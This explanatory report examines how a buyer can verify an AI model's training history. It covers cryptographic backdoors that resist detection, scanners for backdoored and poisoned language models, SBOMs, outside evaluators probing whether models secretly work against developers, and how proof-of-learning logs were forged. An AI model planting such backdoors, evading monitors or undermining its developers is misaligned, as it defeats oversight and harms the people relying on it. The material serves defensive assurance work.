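Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a backdoor to any model so that nobody can find it through queries. The trainer adds a component that checks for a valid digital signature hidden in small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount. If the input contains one, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

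To trigger the backdoor without the secret key, a tester would have to forge a signature, which nobody can do in a realistic amount of time if the signature scheme is secure. Even a tester who could query both the original model and the altered one could not find an input on which they differ. Seeing somebody else use the backdoor does not help, because a signature made for one input does not work on another. The backdoor can also be designed to survive further training.

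More testing can improve the chance of finding an ordinary trigger, but it makes no practical difference here. This conclusion depends on only one assumption, which is standard in cryptography and similar to those online banking depends on.

This result covers only testers who send queries, so someone who inspected the weights might notice the added component. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that stay hidden from an inspector who has the weights and the training data, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution.

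### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the guarantee against inspectors to networks with many layers. Their theorem has three constraints:

- The first layer is a table of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. It turns each input into a shorter list of numbers, and training never changes it.
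- The remaining layers do not stretch or shrink the differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs consist of whole numbers in a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

Let n be the number of values in an input and m the number that the first layer produces. The theorem states that a trainer can modify any efficient training procedure for such networks so that it also produces a secret list z, with

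distance between honest and backdoored models = Õ(√(m/n)),

strength of the backdoor = Ω̃(2^(n/m) ÷ (β√(nm))).

The first expression is an upper limit and the second is a lower limit, and both leave out constants and slowly growing factors. The distance is the largest difference in probability that any test could reveal, even with access to every weight and unlimited computing power. If n = 10,000 and m = 100, and we ignore the omitted factors, the distance is 0.1. An inspector given either an honest or a backdoored model, chosen by a coin toss, could then identify it correctly at most 55% of the time.

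Most backdoors change a model's output when a trigger appears, but this one keeps the output almost the same when an attacker adds z, a list of +1s and −1s, to any input. The attacker could use this to produce false matches or avoid detection. For this kind of backdoor, strength measures how much closer the outputs with and without z are than the outputs of any pair of inputs an outsider could find. In the example above, the strength is about 10²⁷ ÷ β, where β measures how much the later layers distort distances.

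The trainer creates the backdoor by choosing z first and then drawing each row of the first layer so that its product with z is almost zero. For example, if z = (+1, −1, +1) and a row is (2, 5, 3), their product is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. With this row, the input (10, 20, 30) gives 20 + 100 + 90 = 210. Adding z changes the input to (11, 19, 31), which also gives 22 + 95 + 93 = 210. The later layers receive the same number in both cases, so they process both inputs identically. Finding a suitable z from a large first layer would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

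Honestly drawn first layers almost always have such a z too, but nobody knows what it is. The important difference between the two models is therefore whether the trainer knows z, and an inspector cannot determine that from the weights.

The dishonest and honest procedures use the same training data and the same rule for updating the weights. They differ only in how they draw the random numbers for the first layer, so even a perfect list of the training data would not expose the backdoor. The assessor would need evidence of how the trainer drew those numbers, such as a seed fixed by a prior commitment.

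Bogdanov and colleagues built a small demonstration with pictures of clothing. The network treated a picture of an ankle boot and its altered version as much more alike than two different boots. The network's first layer reduced 784 values to 256, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little about undetectability at that size. The researchers leave an exact calculation to future work.

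### Do these theorems cover language models?

The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues does not cover ordinary language models, because their first layer is a table of embeddings that training adjusts, rather than a fixed set of random numbers. Adding 1 to a token's number also produces an unrelated token instead of a slightly different input. Even an ordinary image classifier would probably break the second constraint, because its later layers have to reduce many values to a few categories.

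Other researchers have designed backdoors for language models that stay hidden from someone who has the weights. Their method requires indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it does its job. Bogdanov and colleagues describe it as far from practical, and add that even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled programs in that design.

These theorems therefore do not show that a backdoor in the hospital's assistant could go undetected by an assessor who had the weights. The query-only result has no such restriction, so if the hospital can only send queries, it cannot rule out a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

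### What scanners can find

Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are much cruder than those in the theorems, and scanners catch some of them. The US intelligence research agency IARPA ran a programme on the problem, called TrojAI, starting in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs more computing power and was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions.

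Trigger inversion is difficult on language models because there are so many possible triggers. A scanner called BAIT searches for the backdoor's output instead. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT gives the model an ordinary prompt and the first token of a possible reply, then repeats this for every token in the vocabulary. If a token begins the attacker's planted text, a backdoored model tends to complete that text whatever the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the search has 100,000 starting points instead of 10¹⁵. BAIT works only if the backdoor produces a fixed text.

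Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has a model generate text without a prompt, because the model may reproduce a trigger it memorised during training. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. With only 13 clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence.

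The hospital's vendor could reasonably run such a scan on its base model. If the prior probability of a fixed-output backdoor were 1%, a clean result from a scanner that detects 88% of them would lower that probability to about 0.1%. A clean result would be much weaker evidence against other kinds of backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter rather than a particular phrase. When the researchers generated 512 pieces of text without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor.

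Other methods examine a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt:

- *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Features of their internal activity separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers had planted the triggers and knew what they were.
- *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that recognised when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Some worked without any information about the trigger.
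- *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for spikes of activity in LoRA add-ons. In tests with 12,475 backdoor prompts and as many clean ones, it rejected 98.5% of the former and let through 96.6% of the latter.

These results are impressive, but the detectors respond only when a triggered prompt arrives, and an assessor who does not know the trigger may never send one. They are therefore better suited to monitoring a service than to certifying a model beforehand. They also need access to the model's internals, so the vendor would have to run them. At LoRAScan's false-positive rate, a hospital sending 2,000 clean requests a day would lose about 68 of them to blocking.

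Finding a trigger does not establish a model's training history either. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural" trojans when they learn a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a weakness even though nobody planted it. A phrase that made the hospital's assistant ignore its instructions would be a good reason not to deploy the assistant, but it would not prove sabotage.

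### Which provenance claims can queries still support?

By these arguments, runtime-only evaluation cannot prove any claim that nothing else happened during training. The most important such claim is that the declared training data is complete, which queries cannot prove because an undeclared document may affect only inputs that the tester never tries. Queries also cannot prove that the trainer followed the declared procedure exactly, because a change in how random numbers were drawn can leave no usable trace. Nor can they prove that a model has no backdoor, or that one document was entirely excluded from training, since a model trained without that document may behave the same as one trained with it.

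Positive results from canary and lineage tests are still useful, including any that reveal a source missing from the vendor's list. Negative results from membership tests are also still useful if the assessor has measured the tests' detection rate.

Queries can help prove who trained a model if the trainer prepared for this. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using their secret z as proof of authorship. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check it by querying the model with an input of all zeros and then with z. If the outputs are almost identical, the person who revealed z very probably trained the model or got the secret from someone who did. This works only for the networks their theorem covers, and it would show who trained the model but not what data they used.

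## What can records, signatures and outside inspectors establish?

Accurate records can establish facts that querying the model cannot, such as which training script the vendor ran. A digital signature shows who made a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is accurate. An outside inspector can check the records against the files and systems they describe, if the developer allows it.

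### Following a file from the training cluster to the user

A published model is usually a folder with several files of weights, a tokenizer and some settings. To sign it, the publisher's software hashes each file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The user's software hashes the files again and compares the hashes with those in the signed manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common tool for signing models in 2025.

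Attackers can steal a signing key that a publisher keeps for years. Sigstore, a free signing service that the tool supports, avoids this by issuing a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and ties a temporary key to a named account. It also records each signature in a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from unnoticed.

The log works by hashing its entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value called the root remains. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄,

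root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)).

To prove that the first entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₂ and H(h₃, h₄), and anyone can recompute the root. For a log of N entries, a proof needs about log₂ N such values, or about 30 for a billion entries. Deleting or altering an old entry would change the root, so observers who saved earlier roots would notice. A publisher can also search the log for signatures that somebody else made in its name. But the log contains only what people submit, so it cannot reveal a model or training run that a developer kept secret.

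A signature on a finished model file does not link the file to its training. For ordinary software, build records provide this link by naming the source code and tools that produced a program. The best-known scheme, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), has three main build levels. Level 1 requires a build record. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to generate and sign the record. Level 3 also requires the platform to isolate each build and keep the signing key out of reach of the build's code, so a malicious script cannot forge the record.

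A developer can treat training as a build, with the weights as the output and the script, base model and datasets as inputs. The hospital's vendor would then produce a chain of records like this:

1. The training platform hashes the finished weights and signs a record that lists the hashes of the script, the base model and the datasets.
2. The vendor compresses the weights and signs a second record that links the old hash to the new one.
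3. The vendor signs the compressed file and enters the signature in the public log.
4. The vendor's server checks the signature just before loading the file. It must also check that the signer is the one it expects, since an attacker can validly sign a malicious file under another name.

If somebody poisoned the fine-tuning data before the first step, all four steps would still succeed. The list of inputs may also be incomplete, because SLSA's version 1.0 specification requires only a best effort at completeness, even at level 3. A valid record could therefore omit an extra file that a script downloaded during training, unless the platform blocked or logged the script's network access. If the vendor runs the training platform itself, its signature adds little evidence beyond the vendor's own claims. A record from a cloud company with no stake in the model would be better evidence.

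The hospital can read these records and check their signatures, but it has no file to compare them with.

### A bill of materials for AI

Build records are scattered and hard for a buyer to read. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a structured list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which agencies from several other countries also endorsed, sets a baseline for all software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) adds that AI systems may need more elements.

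The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026) proposes those extra elements. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published the official text on 12 May 2026. The working group brings together the national cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, and it prepared the guidance with the European Commission. It sorts the elements into seven clusters:

- *Metadata* identifies who wrote the SBOM, when and with what tool, and includes the author's signature.
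- *System-level properties* cover the system's components, the flow of data between them and the use of customers' data.
- *Models* cover each model's identity, origin, training and limitations.
- *Dataset properties* cover the data used over a model's whole life, including for testing.
- *Infrastructure* covers the software needed to run the system, with a link to a list of hardware if one exists.
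- *Security properties* cover protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities.
- *Key performance indicators* cover measures such as robustness to attack and uptime.

The models cluster has 13 elements, including a hash of the weights or other model files and the algorithm used to compute it. An author who has no access to the file should enter "unknown". Lineage belongs in the model description, since it has no element of its own. There the author can name the model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled.

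The training properties element covers the techniques used in pretraining and later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The working group's example entry is a link to existing documentation, such as a model card. The hospital could therefore follow the link and find the unsigned fact sheet it already has. The SBOM's signature would cover the link but not the page it points to, which the vendor could still edit.

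The datasets cluster is more specific. Its ten elements include a hash of the dataset file, the sensitivity of the contents, the licence and any earlier dataset it largely derives from. The provenance element covers the sources, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps and, for synthetic data, how the creator generated it. An inspector could use these entries to pick a dataset, find the file and recompute its hash. But the guidance has no element for the random seed, the order of the examples or a statement that the list of datasets is complete.

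An SBOM for the hospital's assistant might include these entries:

| Element | What the vendor enters | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Author's signature | Signed by the vendor on 3 November 2026 | Checkable by the buyer |
| Model hash | Hash of the compressed file on the server | Checkable by an inspector |
| Lineage | Fine-tuned from version 2 of the named base model | Checkable by the buyer with a statistical test, and by an inspector from the weights |
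| Training properties | Three passes of supervised fine-tuning, then safety training | Checkable by an inspector, from logs and checkpoints |
| Dataset 1, hash | Hash of the hospital's 1,200 discharge protocols | Checkable by the buyer |
| Dataset 2, hash | Hash of 18,800 medical questions and answers | Checkable by an inspector |
| Dataset 2, sensitivity | Contains no patient records | Checkable by an inspector, by sampling |
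| Dataset 2, provenance | Written by clinicians working for a contractor | Taken on trust, unless the contractor opens its records |
| Pretraining data | Link to the base model publisher's description | Taken on trust |

The hospital can check the fifth entry because it still has the protocols and can hash them itself, as long as the vendor hashed the files exactly as it received them. A match would show that the vendor listed the right files, but the hospital would need something like a canary test to find out whether the vendor trained on them. The hospital's biggest worry is that the vendor secretly used other customers' letters, and those would not appear in the table.

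The working group writes that its elements are not mandatory. A briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), contrasts this with parallel duties in the EU AI Act, but suggests that an SBOM could help companies meet some of those duties. The working group also warns that an SBOM alone is not enough, and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security bulletins.

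A software bill of materials (SBOM) is most useful for finding which systems contain a component known to be flawed. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, a hospital with SBOMs for all its systems can search them for the model's name in minutes. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, presents faster responses to vulnerabilities as a main benefit. SBOMs help most with vendors that are honest but careless.

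### The EU's public summary of training data

In July 2025 the European Commission issued a three-part template for the training-data summary that providers of general-purpose models must publish.

The first part identifies the provider and model and gives the approximate amount of each type of data. For text, the provider chooses one of three bands. The middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amount of text could differ by a factor of 10,000 between two models in that band.

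The second part covers sources. The provider names the large public datasets it used, says whether it licensed private ones, and describes any user data and synthetic data. For material it collected from the web, it names its crawlers, gives the period of collection and lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third part describes how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

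These thresholds suit copyright owners with large websites better than security assessors. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents. An attacker could place that many on a small site ranked far below the top 10%, and a complete and accurate summary would not list that site. The summary also has no file hashes, so an outsider cannot match it to a particular dataset.

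The Commission's AI Office enforces the requirement. Under the Act, it monitors whether providers have met their obligations, but it does not assess the training data work by work for copyright compliance. Other people can check small parts of a summary. For example, a website owner whose server logs show visits from a provider's crawler can check whether the summary lists the site, though a missing site may only have fallen below the threshold.

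Some early summaries came from makers of open models, including Hugging Face for SmolLM3 and the Swiss public project behind Apertus. Both also documented their training data in detail elsewhere, so outsiders can check the summaries against that documentation. A summary from a company that keeps its data private is much harder to check. Many older models may not have a summary yet, because their compliance deadline is August 2027.

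The hospital would learn little from a summary in any case. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The vendor's fine-tuning would use far less, so the vendor would not have to write a summary, and the base model's summary would not cover patient letters.

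### How complete and accurate are disclosures?

Studies of AI documentation have found many gaps. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for over 70% of them and the wrong licence for over 50% of the rest. Licences are among the easiest facts to record, so entries about labelling or filtering are unlikely to be more complete or accurate.

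Large companies also withhold much information. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and training data was among the lowest-scoring subjects. The 2025 edition changed the questions and the group of companies, so the fall only roughly measures a change in behaviour. The score also does not measure accuracy, since a false answer can look as informative as a true one.

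Accuracy is harder to study because researchers need independent evidence of what happened. Disclosures can omit facts, as when Cursor did not name Composer 2's base model, or get them wrong, as one Pythia model's documentation apparently did. The Pythia case is more worrying for an assessor because its developers published their data and had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Two cases are too few to calculate an error rate, and errors in private models would be much harder to discover.

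### Why the debate moved to inspectors

A 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, which strongly influenced the current debate over inspectors, argued that query access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Part of their case was that an auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They also argued that access to the code, data and internal test results lets an auditor trace a failure to its source and design better tests.

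Developers' main objection to wider access was that it would leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues argued that technical, legal and physical safeguards could reduce this risk, such as having auditors work on the developer's premises. Developers have since begun to adopt that arrangement, which they call embedded evaluation.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started to receive this access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models for safety problems, and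 Goodfire, which studies their internal workings.

### What the inspectors can see and publish

METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share such details when an assessment needs them.

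Each of OpenAI's agreements covers a narrower task. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length, and the table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access to training | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk assessors, except for architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can redact narrow categories; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
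| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Selected checkpoints, training data and results | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, sample outputs and monitoring records from that run | Own findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
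| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results | Own findings, but no results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems | Some findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to checking a model's training history. Six Apollo researchers will spend four months assessing four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that they will see the relevant code and datasets, as well as the rewards and available reasoning from reinforcement learning, and can query intermediate checkpoints. They could find a reward that encouraged the wrong behaviour, which no test of the finished model could reliably do. But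 the agreement limits them to certain models and periods, and OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

Critics argue that this falls well short of the September promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointing out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved. It also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

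OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is true, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also makes it. But Slack access is still important for provenance, because an engineer who added a last-minute dataset may have mentioned it to a colleague without formally recording it. An assessor who reads only the documents that OpenAI selects would miss it.

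None of the inspectors' published assignments includes confirming that a developer's list of training data is complete. Most cover how models behave and how well the developer monitors them.

### Confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private. Details of a training method could help competitors, and descriptions of safeguard weaknesses could help attackers. Attackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and separately probed its public systems, though it believed they had not accessed sensitive information.

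Redactions still make a report harder to check. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up. The assessment was separate from the embedded programme and began before it, so the programme's newer terms may lead to fewer redactions.

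METR sensibly published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where they have to rely on its judgement. With almost no effort, a developer could also publish a hash of the unredacted report. A court or regulator that later obtained the full text could then confirm that nobody had changed it since the hash was published.

### Cost

Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. METR's budget is much smaller. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments for all its work in the six months to August 2026.

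Inspectors are at least as short of time as of money. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 140 working days, for one question at one company. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had 18 working days between them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, whose work one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, described as often wrong or missing key details. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.) An inspector with a week may learn more from a hundred well-chosen documents than from a million, but someone has to choose them.

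### Independence

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own inspectors, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. Financial ties can add to the pressure. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz, who compares Goodfire's role to contract work, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

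Employees also need to feel safe talking to inspectors. Shortly before OpenAI announced its programme, it fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz writes that the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in a safety collaboration with outsiders. Whether or not the firings were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

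The best evidence that an inspector is independent is a published finding that the inspected company would have preferred to avoid, and METR has several. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It reached that view after reading a private version of the report and other internal data. In separate three-week exercises, METR staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, the second time with a colleague from Redwood Research.

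These findings show that an invited inspector can disagree in public, but not what would happen if an inspector found something that threatened a major product launch. Regulators could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning inspectors themselves or paying them from a common fund, but Anthropic notes that there is no settled system yet for funding independent evaluation.

### What an inspector could check for the hospital

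METR is unlikely to inspect the hospital's vendor, but the hospital could pay an ordinary security auditor to spend a few days at the vendor's office. The auditor could hash the file on the server and compare it with the SBOM, use the weights to confirm which base model the vendor started from, and read a sample of the fine-tuning data. The auditor should choose the sample, and should interview the engineers who ran the training as well as the manager who wrote the fact sheet.

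They could also compare the declared training with the vendor's cloud bills. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Suppose the assistant has 8 billion weights, and the vendor made three passes over 20,000 examples of 500 tokens each, which comes to 30 million tokens. The total is

6 × 8,000,000,000 × 30,000,000 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

A modern AI chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the training run in an hour. If the bills show 40 chip-hours, the auditor should ask about the other 39. Failed runs and experiments may well explain them, and the vendor should have logs of both.

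This check could expose a large undeclared dataset, but not a small one. Adding 250 patient letters of the same length would take about 45 extra seconds, which nobody would notice on a bill. The vendor could also have trained on a computer that the auditor never saw. The auditor would need evidence produced during training to rule out either possibility.

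## Can the training itself be checked?

A verifier can check training if the developer records it as it happens. For a small fine-tuning job, the verifier can repeat the whole run. For larger runs, the verifier can replay a sample of steps, rely on a trusted program or chip, or ask for a cryptographic proof. Such a proof currently takes about a thousand times as long to produce as the training step it covers.

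### Commit, save and replay

Most methods build on the same protocol:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the data, the code and the random seed. A commitment is a value, usually a hash, that fixes a choice without revealing it.
2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples the program used in between.
3. After training, the verifier picks some of those intervals at random.
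4. For each one, the verifier loads the earlier weights, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the later weights.

The order is important. A developer who knew the verifier's choices in advance could train honestly in those intervals and cheat in the others.

Suppose the verifier checks each step with probability p and always recognises a false one. The chance that k false steps all escape is

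(1 − p)ᵏ.

If each training step has a 1% chance of being checked (p = 0.01), a single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, but 300 false steps all go undetected only about 5% of the time. Sampling therefore catches large frauds much more reliably than small ones.

A small fraud may be enough to do harm. The 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues totaled 420,000 tokens. Some training programs process more than that in one step, so an attacker could fit all 250 documents into a single step that a 1% check would almost certainly miss. This does not establish whether poison packed that tightly would survive the rest of training.

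The hospital's vendor made three passes over 20,000 examples in batches of 100, which took 600 steps. If the vendor had secretly added 250 patient letters and used each one three times, they would have fit into eight extra steps. A random check of 1% of the steps would miss all eight 92% of the time.

The whole fine-tuning run takes only about an hour on one chip, so an auditor could replay all of it. Suliman and colleagues found that repeating a step on the same type of chip, with suitable settings, gave identical results, so the auditor could require every weight to match exactly. A match would be strong evidence that the vendor's list of fine-tuning data is complete, and no test of the finished model can provide that evidence. The auditor would need to see the data and the weights, but full replay is probably the best option for a job this size.

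### How Proof-of-Learning was broken

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the first well-known version of this protocol, Proof-of-Learning, in 2021 to settle disputes over stolen models. The real owner would have a log of the training, and Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take a thief as much computation as training the model.

The verifier repeats a few steps and accepts them if

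d(W, W′) < δ,

where W is the recorded set of weights, W′ is the verifier's, d measures the distance between them and δ is the tolerance.

The tolerance is needed because of the rounding differences that Suliman and colleagues measured. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Training repeats such sums billions of times. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that two models trained on different types of graphics processor can end up with different weights even with the same seed and data order.

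A forger can exploit the tolerance. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier attack that was tested against a verifier that compared weights only every 100 steps and let them differ by 10%. They found that comparing weights more often easily defeated it. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across many settings.

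The attacks exploited two weaknesses. Nobody had a precise model of how rounding errors grow during training, so the verifier could not set a tolerance that reliably separated those errors from forgery. The verifier also saved time by checking only the largest weight changes, because false steps were expected to be large. A forger who knew this rule could influence which steps were checked.

Choosing steps at random after the developer has committed to the log fixes the second weakness but not the first. Fang and colleagues, who included some of the protocol's inventors, concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

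### Proof-of-Training-Data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues took on a harder problem than Proof-of-Learning, which checks whether someone did the work of training a model. Proof-of-Training-Data must establish which data the trainer used, and it must withstand forgers willing to use more computation than the original training required.

Their first defence takes the choice of random numbers away from the trainer. The seed has to be

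s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a short random number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. A public formula turns s into the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Changing one character in one example changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of the examples. A forger crafting an example to push the weights in a particular direction needs to know the weights at that point in training. But those weights depend on the seed, which depends on the example. The rule would also make it much harder to hide a backdoor in the random numbers of a model's first layer, because the trainer could no longer choose them freely.

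The second defence uses the fact that a model briefly fits recent examples especially well. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d.

A passage's score is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on the passage, so losses of 3.20 and 3.05 give a score of 0.15. On average, the score for a segment of the data is highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then slowly falls. Fake intermediate checkpoints made by averaging two real ones don't show this pattern. If a forger joins the records of two different runs, memorization of earlier segments ends abruptly at the join.

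Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens. Scoring 1% of the data was enough for the new tests, which used 1.3% as much computation as the training. A verifier can therefore apply them to every segment and replay only the suspicious ones.

Detecting secretly added training data still requires replay. When the researchers added 50% more data to one segment using similar text, or 5% more using computer code, the weights changed more than usual during that segment, and replaying it confirmed that something was wrong. Small additions can go undetected, including those that insert a backdoor, and the researchers acknowledge that a trainer might hide a larger one by secretly lowering the learning rate.

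The protocol also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the trainer cannot hash data that the model has not generated yet. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training large models.

Finally, the verifier has to see the developer's data, code and weights, which could then leak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an earlier proposal by Yonadav Shavit, one of the three researchers, to reduce this risk by running the checks on a neutral group of computers that both sides trust.

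### Training Witnesses

The system in *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) moves the replay to the trainer's own computer. An attesting program runs alongside the training, records every step and immediately repeats some of them. The outside verifier checks the record without rerunning anything. The repeated steps run on the same hardware as the originals, which avoids most rounding problems.

#### The chained record

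The record begins with hashes of the starting weights and the training function, the settings, and a random number that identifies the run. Each training step then adds an entry containing:

- fingerprints of the weights and of the optimizer state (the running averages of past changes that many training programs keep) before the step;
- hashes of the data;
- fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer state after the step;
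- a random decision on whether to check the step, and the result if the program checks it.

Every entry also includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or alter an entry without breaking the chain. The program signs each entry with a key it uses only once. It calculates the random decision from the entry and secret material, so the trainer has to commit to a step before finding out whether the program will check it.

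A dishonest trainer could repeat a run until all its false steps escaped detection. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, this would take about 20 attempts on average. The protocol therefore allows one attempt per registered run and treats an abandoned run as a failure.

#### The projection of the weights

At every step, the program multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table of random numbers to get a much smaller table, then hashes the result. Saving a full copy of the weights each time would be far too slow.

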